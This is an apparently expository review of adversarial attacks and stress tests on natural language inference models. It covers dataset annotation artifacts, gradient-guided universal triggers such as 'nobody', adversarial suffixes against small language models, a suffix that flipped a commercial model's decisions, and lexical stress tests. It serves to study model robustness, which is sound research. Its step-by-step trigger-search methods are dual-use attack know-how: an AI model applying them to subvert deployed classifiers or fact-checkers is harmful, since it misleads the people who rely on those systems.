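# Adversarial attacks and stress tests for natural language inference models

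## Textual entailment and what it means to evade a classifier

Natural language inference (NLI), which many researchers call textual entailment, is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. A system takes the premise as given and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. For years researchers treated scores on this task as a measure of how well a program understands language. From 2018 on, several papers showed that programs with high scores could change their answers when one word was added, or fail on simple kinds of sentence pairs that were rare in the standard test sets.

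In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the people who wrote their dataset instructions that included an example. Its premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field."

- "There are animals outdoors." This is entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral. The dogs might be puppies and there might be a stick, but the caption settles neither.
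- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same photo, since some pets somewhere are certainly sitting on a couch. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this problem with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost nothing is a contradiction, but if they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Tying both sentences to one photographed scene reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

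### Loose and strict entailment

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. NLI researchers deliberately chose a looser definition. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first competition on the task, defined entailment in the PASCAL research network's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Under their definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary background knowledge. The guidelines for a later round, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), give what had become the standard wording, that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

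One pair from the 2005 competition shows how strict entailment differs from what a normal reader would infer. The text mentions a May 1993 gunfight at the airport in Guadalajara, Mexico, that killed seven people, including Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers recognised that it does not strictly follow, because the shooting could have wounded the cardinal, who then died some months later, in 1994. They still labelled the pair as entailment because any normal reader would conclude that he died in 1993, and their rule was that very probable inferences count.

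The gold label, the one a dataset counts as correct, records what people usually conclude. A model that answers neutral in the cardinal example is therefore marked wrong, even though a logician would give the same answer. This affects how to interpret researchers' later claims about "failures of reasoning".

### How crowdworkers wrote the data

Most of the models under attack learned the task from two datasets. The first is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman and colleagues took captions from an existing photo collection and showed them, without the photos, to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, split evenly over the three labels.

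For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers then chose a label without knowing the author's. A label became gold if at least three of the five people agreed on it, which happened for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. All the test pairs went through this check, but most of the training pairs did not, so their label is the one the author was trying to illustrate.

SNLI's sentences are short and concrete because they were based on photo captions. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI), a set of 433,000 pairs meant to be harder. They collected the pairs in almost the same way, with 387 workers, but took the premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the September 11 attacks. The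 training set contains only five of the ten genres, so half of the test pairs come from genres that a model has not seen in training. The premises are also longer, averaging 22 words compared with 14 in SNLI.

Both datasets share a weakness that comes from how they were built. People who have to invent hundreds of false captions fall into habits, which left annotation artifacts, or patterns that reveal the label.

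### The models under attack

The simplest target is the word-alignment model. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, argued that much of the task can be done by matching words. If the premise says that Bob cannot sleep because of a thunderstorm, one can infer "Bob is awake" by matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". Their model represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), pairs it with the most related words in the other sentence, compares each pair separately and adds up the results. The basic version ignores word order but still got 86.3% on SNLI. It also wrongly labelled "A band watches the fans play" as entailed by a premise in which the fans are watching.

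Recurrent encoders read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) ran such a network over each sentence in both directions and reduced the sentence to one vector. A small classifier received the two vectors, their product and their difference, and the best version reached 84.5% accuracy on SNLI. The model in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), known as ESIM, combines recurrent layers with word alignment and reached 88.0%. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scored only 72.2% on MultiNLI.

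BERT is a transformer, a network in which every word's representation draws directly on every other word's. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it by continuing to train all its parameters on labelled pairs. The premise and hypothesis enter as one sequence with a separator between them, and the model predicts the label from the final vector of a special marker at the front. The larger BERT model got 86.7% on MultiNLI, 4.6 points above the previous best.

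A language model can be prompted to do NLI without any training on the task. The user puts the two sentences and the possible answers into the prompt. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) offered the labels as lettered options and took the letter with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. With no solved examples in the prompt, the Llama and Mistral models of the time did rather poorly on most of the datasets. One example helped a lot, and beyond three or four the gains were small. These were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

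### What "confident" means

The trained classifiers above end in the same step. The network computes one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all three labels

Suppose the scores are 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, and the model predicts entailment. Most attacks involve searching for an edit to the input that changes the prediction. For example, if an edit moves the scores to 1.5, 1 and 2, the probabilities become 31%, 19% and 51%, and the model predicts contradiction.

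A "confident" prediction is one whose top probability is close to 100%, whether or not it is correct. Training rewards the model for raising the gold label's probability, regardless of whether the annotators were unanimous or split three to two. Madaan and colleagues discuss another way to read the probabilities, as an estimate of how a crowd of people would divide over the labels. For one SNLI pair about a smiling woman in costume, three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. A model that gave neutral 60% there would look unsure if the probability were read as confidence, but it would exactly match the share of annotators who chose neutral.

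### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack is a change to a trained model's input that causes a wrong prediction. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The idea of evasion comes from computer security. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversary who manipulates samples to get past a system already in use. Most people who attack NLI models do so to find out what the model relies on, not because they have such an adversary in mind.

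Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's gradients, which show how much each label's score would rise or fall if a word's vector moved slightly in a given direction. The attacker can use them to find a damaging word quickly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The search is easier if those outputs include probabilities. An attacker who sees entailment drop from 84% to 70% knows that the last edit helped, while one who sees only the label "entailment" can't tell whether an edit helped until the label flips.

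Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these attacks error-generic and error-specific.

Fact-checking shows why the distinction matters. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites a competition on inference from clinical-trial data and a semi-automated fact-checker that relies on NLI. If a checker takes a trusted article as the premise and a circulating claim as the hypothesis, an attacker who only wants a false claim to avoid being marked as a contradiction can settle for a neutral label. An attacker who wants the claim marked as supported has to produce entailment, which is harder and does more damage.

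### Why a pair of sentences is awkward to attack

The definition of evasion implicitly requires the prediction to be wrong after the edit. *When Not to Classify* (2017) states this requirement for classifiers in general: the altered input changes the classifier's decision to one that disagrees with what people would say. The requirement is easy to meet with images, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone adds noise too faint to see.

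An NLI label applies to a premise and hypothesis as a pair, so an edit to either one can change the correct label. For example, suppose "dogs" is replaced with "puppies" in the premise about the dogs. The label for the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" stays the same, since puppies are animals too, but the same edit changes the correct label for "Young dogs are running" from neutral to entailment.

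It also matters whether an attacker edits the premise or the hypothesis. Making the hypothesis more general preserves entailment. For example, "Two dogs are in a field" entails both "Dogs are outdoors" and "Animals are outdoors". Making the premise more general can break the entailment, because two animals in a field might be cows. Putting "no" in front reverses the rule, so "No animals are outdoors" entails "No dogs are outdoors", but not vice versa. A flipped prediction therefore doesn't by itself show that an attack succeeded, since the correct label may have changed too. To claim success, the attacker needs a label-preserving edit, one that leaves the correct label unchanged, and some evidence that the edit did this.

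### The precedent from reading comprehension

The best-known earlier attempt to get round this problem in language is Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They tested systems that answered questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by selecting a passage from it. Since changing even one word can change what a paragraph means, they left the existing text unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembled the question without answering it.

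Their main method starts from the question, for example "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program swaps key words for opposites or near neighbours (ABC becomes NBC, domestic becomes foreign), picks a fake answer and turns the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the true answer. The attack then tests the remaining sentences on the model and keeps the one that harms its performance most.

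Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. A cruder variant, which needed a model's output probabilities to search for any ten words that would confuse it, brought four models down to an average of 6.7%. People's scores fell far less, from 92.6% to 89.2% with one randomly chosen distractor. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one model's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for an answer to the question, which is strong evidence that the original answers were still correct.

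Jia and Liang also distinguished oversensitive models from "overly stable" ones. Image classifiers are oversensitive, in that their output changes even when the meaning does not. The reading systems were overly stable and treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. An NLI model can have either fault, and a test for one will miss the other.

Retraining on such distractors did little to protect one model against a modified version of the attack. Its score under the original attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, but it scored only 39.2% when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names as answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) addressed this by varying both the position and the fake answers during training.

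The method does not transfer easily to NLI. In reading comprehension, an added sentence is harmless as long as it does not contradict the answer, because the question concerns only one fact. An NLI label depends on the whole of both sentences. Adding an unrelated claim to the hypothesis turns an entailment pair neutral, since the 2005 guidelines require the premise to support all of the hypothesis. Adding to the premise is safer, but it can also change the label. A neutral pair stays neutral only if the new sentence has no bearing on the hypothesis, yet a good distractor has to seem relevant to it.

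Adding information to a text can never undo strict entailment, but it can undo even entailment under the loose definition, which requires only that the hypothesis be "most likely true". For example, if the Guadalajara text also said that the cardinal died in hospital the following January, the hypothesis that he died in 1993 would be false.

In 96.6% of the question-answering failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model had picked its answer from the added distractor sentence. An NLI model chooses among three fixed labels rather than picking text, so an attacker has to find out which words push it towards which label.

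## 2018–2019: Words that give the label away, and triggers that exploit them

In 2018 two research groups trained NLI classifiers on hypotheses alone, and the classifiers did much better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI. A classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than that guess, because the label depends on how the two sentences relate. Someone who reads only "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" can't tell whether it follows from a sentence they haven't read.

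*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) predicted labels from the hypothesis alone using fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that registers only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a text contains. It got 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it got 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training set and 52.3% for the others, compared with about 35% for guessing. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same check on ten datasets, using a version of the recurrent encoder from Conneau and colleagues. This model got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets.

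A high hypothesis-only score can reflect knowledge about the world rather than a fault in the data. One of the ten datasets asks whether the things mentioned in a sentence have properties such as awareness. The hypothesis-only classifier got 86.6% on it, beating the best published result of 80.6%, partly because common knowledge is enough to judge hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient", which it correctly rejected without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from a flaw in the data, since an NLI system ought to know that people are sentient and campaigns aren't. SNLI's clues are harder to excuse, because nothing about the world makes a sentence about someone sleeping especially likely to be false, yet in SNLI such a sentence is usually a contradiction.

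### How the clues got in

The clues come from how workers wrote the hypotheses. One SNLI caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on a loading dock. For neutral, the worker added a motive for the woman, to provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker used "not" and wrote that she is not taking money for her sticks.

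Thousands of workers took the same shortcuts. A quick way to write something definitely true is to make the caption vaguer, so entailed hypotheses often contain words like "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" and "at least". A neutral hypothesis needs a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention, so words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" suggest neutral. For a false sentence, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or described the people in the photo as asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos show dogs.

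Poliak and colleagues counted how often each word appeared with each label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "asleep" and "sleeps" were also among the ten words most indicative of contradiction.

The instructions may have made this worse. The sample that Bowman and colleagues showed their workers has an entailed sentence containing "animals" and "outdoors", and a neutral one ending "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this sample primed the workers to write similar sentences. They also found clues that don't depend on particular words. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. In 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest, which suggests that some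 workers just deleted words from the caption.

Each pair can still be labeled correctly despite these patterns. For example, a caption about a running dog contradicts the hypothesis that the dog is asleep. The problem is the mix of examples, which is hard to fix once the dataset has been built. Deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave only neutral and entailed examples with that word, so the word would then give away a different label.

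### Measuring how much a word gives away

To rank the clues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label. The word "sleeping" occurs in 30 of them, of which 24 are contradictions, 4 are neutral and 2 are entailments.

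- The probability of picking a contradiction that contains "sleeping" is 24/900, or about 0.027.
- The probability of "sleeping" is 30/900, or about 0.033, and the probability of contradiction is 1/3. Their product is about 0.011.
- The ratio is 2.4, and its natural logarithm is about 0.88.

If the word were unrelated to the label, 10 of the 30 sentences would be contradictions, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. For "sleeping" and entailment, the ratio is 0.2 and the PMI is about −1.6, so the word is evidence against entailment.

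Raw PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets a ratio of 3, the highest possible here. To avoid this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing the score. The rare word's counts become 101, 100 and 100, which are nearly equal. A word that occurs in 2,400 contradictions, 400 neutral sentences and 200 entailments ends up with counts of 2,500, 500 and 300, so it is still strongly associated with contradiction. Even the five SNLI words most strongly associated with contradiction by this smoothed score each occur in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, so the hypothesis-only classifier must be combining many small clues.

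Models that receive both sentences could in principle ignore these cues. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a "hard" part, which it had labeled incorrectly. On SNLI, ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy part and 71.3% on the hard part. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. The word-alignment model of Parikh and colleagues showed similar gaps.

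The paper concluded that these models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because pairs that are easy without the premise may also be easy in other ways, and 71.3% is still about twice chance. A more direct test is to put a giveaway word into a sentence where it doesn't belong and see whether the prediction changes.

### Searching for a universal trigger

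Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, which are words or short sequences that push a model towards a chosen wrong label when added to almost any input. They did not decide in advance which words to try. An ordinary attack needs a new search for every sentence, but once someone with white-box access has found a universal trigger, anyone can reuse it.

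The attacker picks a target label, such as contradiction, and looks for the trigger t that makes this average as small as possible:

average over all inputs x of L( target label, f(t; x) )

Here f(t; x) is the model's output for the input with the trigger added, and L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target label. If the target label is contradiction, the loss is about 3.9 when the model gives it a probability of 2% and about 0.01 when the probability is 99%. The attacker averages the loss over many inputs, so a word that works on only one pair has a high average loss.

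Trying every word in the vocabulary on every pair would take too long, so Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of each word from the gradient, adapting an earlier attack called HotFlip. They took the gradient of the loss at the current trigger word. If the loss behaved like a straight line, the effect of swapping in another word would be:

estimated change in loss = (new word's vector − current word's vector) · gradient

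Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the current word is at (1, 1) and the gradient, averaged over a batch of pairs, is (2, −1). A candidate at (0, 2) differs from the current word by (−1, 1), so the estimated change is −1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −3. A candidate at (2, 1) differs by (1, 0), so its estimated change is +2. The first candidate looks promising, while the second would make things worse. This takes a few multiplications per word, which is much less computation than running the model again for each one.

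The estimate is rough, since the loss isn't a straight line and two words can be far apart. The search therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist. For SNLI it ran like this:

1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch and compute the average gradient for that word.
2. Score the whole vocabulary with the estimate and keep the 40 best candidates.
3. Run the model on the batch with the candidates and keep the word that gives the lowest actual loss.
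4. Repeat with new batches until the word stops changing.

For triggers of several words, the search goes through the positions from left to right and can keep several partial sequences at once.

### One word in front of the hypothesis

Wallace and colleagues attacked SNLI models by adding a single word to the front of the hypothesis. They searched for these words on the development set, using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and the word-alignment model, and then measured how much the words hurt performance on the test set. They also tested the words on a third model not used in the search, a version of the word-alignment model whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence.

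| Correct label before the attack | Word added | ESIM | Word-alignment model | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| | championship | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
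| | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |
| | inspiring | 78.0% | 65.8% | 70.6% |

Putting "nobody" in front cut all three models' accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to less than 1%. The held-out model did no better than the other two, so an attacker doesn't need the target model's gradients if the substitute model was trained on similar data. An attacker can also steer a model toward a particular wrong label. The word-alignment model called 99.4% of the entailment pairs contradictions with "nobody" in front, and 94.2% of them neutral with "sad". The triggers worked much less well on contradiction pairs, where the five best words lowered the three models' accuracy by an average of 8, 18 and 19 points.

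Wallace and colleagues then looked up their triggers in the PMI ranking of SNLI's words. "Nobody" came first for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "cats" were in the top hundredth of a percent or so. "Vacation" and "winning", which push predictions towards neutral, ranked equally high for that label. Triggers aimed at entailment matched the ranking less closely. "Least" was near the top, but "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile and "environments" at the 31st, so artifacts don't account for every word the search found.

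They also took words from the top of the PMI list for contradiction and added them to entailment pairs, without searching for triggers. The word-alignment model's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This is the best evidence that the models had picked up the crowdworkers' habits. It also shows that an attacker who has the training data can find triggers by counting words, without using gradients.

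An attacker can also find triggers with only the model and no dataset. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, started from strings of "the the the" and repeatedly swapped words until the model assigned a label with high confidence. The results were gibberish, but about 400 of them could replace the 9,000 real SNLI pairs that the original search used. Searching with them again produced "nobody", which cut ESIM's entailment accuracy from 91% to 0.06%. When Singla and colleagues generated hypotheses without premises, they got "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which cut entailment accuracy to below 1%.

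### Does the correct label survive?

The obvious objection is that "nobody" is a negation. With "nobody" added, the hypothesis "A woman makes a purchase" becomes "Nobody a woman makes a purchase". A reader trying to make sense of that may well take it to mean that nobody makes a purchase, in which case contradiction would be the right answer.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tested how much of a trigger's power comes from this. They attacked a fact-checking model, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), which decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Of the eighteen strongest triggers, eight were negation words such as "nothing" and "neither". On supported claims, the ten best triggers aimed at "refuted" lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.94 to an average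 of 0.06. They then searched again for triggers that also kept the claim close in meaning to the original, as rated by a separate model. Only one of the top eighteen was now a negation word, and the average F1 score under attack rose to 0.70.

In the direction where triggers did the most damage, most of that damage disappeared once the claim had to keep its meaning. The remaining drop, from 0.94 to 0.70, is still considerable, although a similarity score only approximates a person's judgment about the label.

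The negation objection explains only part of the SNLI result. "Tv", "naked" and "championship" don't negate anything, yet each reduced entailment accuracy to nearly zero. The neutral pairs are stronger evidence, because negating a neutral hypothesis normally gives another neutral hypothesis. If a caption leaves open whether the dogs are puppies, it also leaves open whether they are not puppies. Yet when "nobody" was added, the word-alignment model labeled 91.5% of the neutral pairs as contradictions, which is a mistake even if "nobody" is read as a real negation.

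Another complaint is that "championship there are animals outdoors" isn't English, and it's unclear how a model should handle it. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tried to find triggers that read like real phrases. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the numbers to raise the classifier's loss. They kept the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting values, because phrases from further away tended to be garbled. After repeating this from 256 starting points, they chose a phrase that was effective as an attack and had a high probability under the language model GPT-2.

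On SNLI, the trigger "he was jailed" cut ESIM's entailment accuracy from 89.8% to 0.06%, and "there is no" cut its neutral accuracy from 86.5% to 2.5%. Song and colleagues also asked crowdworkers how natural the triggers were. When workers compared triggers on their own, 78% of the answers favoured the new ones and 11% favoured those from Wallace and colleagues' method. When they judged whole texts one at a time, they called 44% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text.

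These ratings measure how the text sounds. Song and colleagues did not ask whether the label was still correct, and a fluent trigger makes an entailment label more likely to be wrong. "He was jailed" is a complete claim that a caption about two dogs does not support, so adding it changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, and a model that stops predicting entailment is right.

The near-zero entailment scores are therefore the most striking results in this work and also the hardest to interpret. Song and colleagues' own control experiment also suggests that they are hard to interpret. They generated 256 random three-word strings, kept the most damaging one, and reduced ESIM's entailment accuracy to 0.4% without using a gradient. The same procedure left accuracy at 17% on neutral pairs and 61% on contradictions.

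The label is more reliable for contradiction pairs, because adding an unrelated claim to a false sentence doesn't make the whole true. With "He could leave" in front, "The pets are sitting on a couch" still contradicts a caption in which they are running through a field. Every contradiction pair that the model gets wrong after such a trigger is added is therefore a real error. The exception is a trigger that negates the hypothesis. "Not" was one of the words that Wallace and colleagues found for pushing predictions towards entailment, and a contradicted hypothesis with "not" in front may be true.

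### Why contradiction resists

Even a perfect model would show some of this asymmetry, because adding content to a hypothesis often breaks entailment but preserves contradiction. A perfect model would also mostly keep its neutral predictions, however, and the SNLI models did not, so this explains only part of their behavior.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that word overlap was the reason. SNLI models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, a shortcut called the lexical overlap heuristic. A fixed word in front of every hypothesis can't exploit this shortcut because it can't match thousands of different premises. The models' predictions fit this explanation. Under the five best triggers, the word-alignment model labeled fewer than 3% of the contradiction pairs as entailment, and nearly all the pairs it stopped labeling as contradiction went to neutral.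 But overlap doesn't explain why the triggers didn't move more contradiction pairs to neutral, since that label doesn't require overlap.

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, proposed a different reason. They tested triggers found on ESIM against ELECTRA, a small transformer with the same architecture as BERT and a more efficient training method. The triggers lowered its accuracy from 90.2% to 25.8% on entailment and from 86.7% to 25.8% on neutral, but only from 91.1% to 83.6% on contradiction. Random words lowered its accuracy by 19 points on entailment and barely changed it on the other labels.

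They argue that contradiction hypotheses already contain so many giveaway words that adding one word associated with another label can't outweigh them. The trigger works only on contradictions that lack such words. As evidence, they give the combined frequency of the five words most strongly associated with each label: 312 for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. These totals equal the sums of the frequencies that Poliak and colleagues had listed six years earlier.

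The idea is plausible, but the counts only weakly support it. The five contradiction words with the highest PMI together appear in at most about 6% of SNLI's contradictions, so they can't protect most of the pairs whose predictions didn't change. For the explanation to hold, many weaker clues would have to protect the rest. Verma and Agarwal compared only the totals for each label. A better test would check whether contradictions without giveaway words flip more often than those with them.

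Singla and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that a label with fewer artifacts is more robust. They based this on an experiment that added words from the gibberish generated for one label to real pairs with another. They report that entailment words reduced accuracy on contradiction pairs from 91% to less than 10%, while contradiction words did little harm. Their figures seem to show the reverse. The model's starting accuracy was 91% on entailment and 79% on contradiction, and the words that reduced the 91% to between 2% and 9% were "nap", "ballet" and "olives", which came from the contradiction gibberish. If so, the experiment agrees with the others that contradiction has the more powerful giveaway words.

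Contradiction pairs resist single-word triggers much better than they resist attacks in general, and longer triggers weaken both of the main explanations for this resistance. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, ESIM's accuracy on contradiction pairs started at 79.8%. "He could leave" reduced it to 54.6%, "he likes to inspire creativity" to 40.1%, and an eight-word phrase about training and achievement to 26.8%. The older search, which could ignore grammar, reduced it to 13.4% with "mammals tall beings interact near". These phrases worked even though none of them can raise the overlap with thousands of different captions, and the hypotheses kept all of their own giveaway words. "Mammals", "beings" and "near" resemble the vague vocabulary of entailed hypotheses, so it seems that enough weak clues for another label can add up.

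Verma and Agarwal also tried to repair ELECTRA by continuing its training for one pass over 6,000 SNLI pairs. Half of the pairs had a trigger in front of the hypothesis but kept their original label. On the attacked pairs, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 90.1% for entailment and from 25.8% to 87.5% for neutral. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by less than two points for those two labels, and contradiction accuracy did not fall.

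The impressive recovery shows that the weakness isn't built into the network's design, but it's less clear what ELECTRA learned. The triggers in the retraining data came from the same search as those in the test, and Jia and Liang had found that a reading system retrained on one kind of distractor failed when the distractor appeared in a different position. ELECTRA may likewise have learned to ignore the first word. Keeping the original label on a sentence like "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" also has a drawback, because it trains the model to answer entailment despite a negation, and sensitivity to negation is one thing the stress tests of 2018 were designed to check.

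### Triggers for language models

Most later work on universal triggers has moved away from entailment, but *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (2025) includes NLI among its tasks. It attacks small language models, with a billion or two parameters, that choose among answer words. The attack adds four to ten tokens to the end of the input. During the search, each position in the suffix holds a weighted blend of tokens so that the attacker can use ordinary gradient methods. The attacker then replaces each blend with a single token. The search also blocks the answer words so that the suffix can't simply spell out a label. The suffixes lower accuracy across several tasks and models, so the weakness isn't confined to classifiers trained on SNLI.

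The 2026 results are less informative about inference. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, filtered candidate triggers by part of speech and by their probability under GPT-2, and tested them only on film reviews. One of their triggers for turning positive reviews negative was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Like "nobody", it can change the correct label, because a review that begins with those words is no longer clearly positive. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, attacked a current commercial model that returns probabilities for a developer's questions instead of writing text. One short suffix per dataset flipped 43% of the model's decisions on documents they had not used to find the suffix.

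## 2018: Stress tests for vocabulary, numbers and distraction

Universal triggers such as "nobody" lower a model's accuracy, but they often change what the sentence means, which puts the correct label in doubt. In 2018 two research groups instead built fixed sets of sentence pairs, with each set testing one simple skill or one kind of distraction, and had people check the labels. One group called its sets stress tests, after the engineering practice of loading a system beyond normal use to find where it breaks.

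### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and changed one word in each to make a hypothesis. Anyone who knows the two words can work out the label:

- "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", on SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene.
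- "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy".
- "A couple drinking wine" is neutral towards "A couple drinking champagne", since the wine might be some other kind.

The replacement words came from lists for people learning English and from WordNet, a hand-built database of synonyms, opposites and categories. All of them occurred in SNLI's training set, so no model trained on it could fail just because it hadn't seen a word. A filter removed unlikely phrases, which can arise when a program replaces "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan.

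Three crowdworkers then checked every pair by answering simple questions. If the two sentences couldn't describe the same event, the pair was a contradiction. If they could, it was neutral when the hypothesis added information and entailment when it didn't. Glockner and colleagues dropped any pair that even one worker found ungrammatical or incorrect, which left 8,193. They estimate that people get 94.1% of these right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so the new test is easier for people. For most models it was much harder:

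| Model | SNLI test | New test | New test, with MultiNLI added to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-alignment model | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Stacked encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% | – |
| WordNet rules, no training | – | 85.8% | – |

The stacked encoder, by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, reads each sentence separately through several recurrent layers. KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives the WordNet relation between each pair of aligned words, lost 5 points, while ESIM lost 22. The two models were almost level on SNLI's own test, so that test hardly measures knowledge of these word relations.

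The last row of the table is for a short list of rules based on WordNet. They give entailment if the replacement word is a synonym or more general, neutral if it is more specific, and contradiction if it is an opposite or another thing of the same kind, such as a different instrument.

These scores need careful interpretation because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat both KIM and the WordNet rules. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend the set only as an addition to SNLI's test set. The skew doesn't account for the other models' errors, though. They were trained on data with evenly split labels and still mislabeled thousands of obvious contradictions.

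The small entailment part is also easy to overlook because of the skew. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, more than KIM (92.1%) or the rules (70.5%). It probably used the lexical overlap heuristic and did not recognise the synonyms.

### Learning vocabulary one pair at a time

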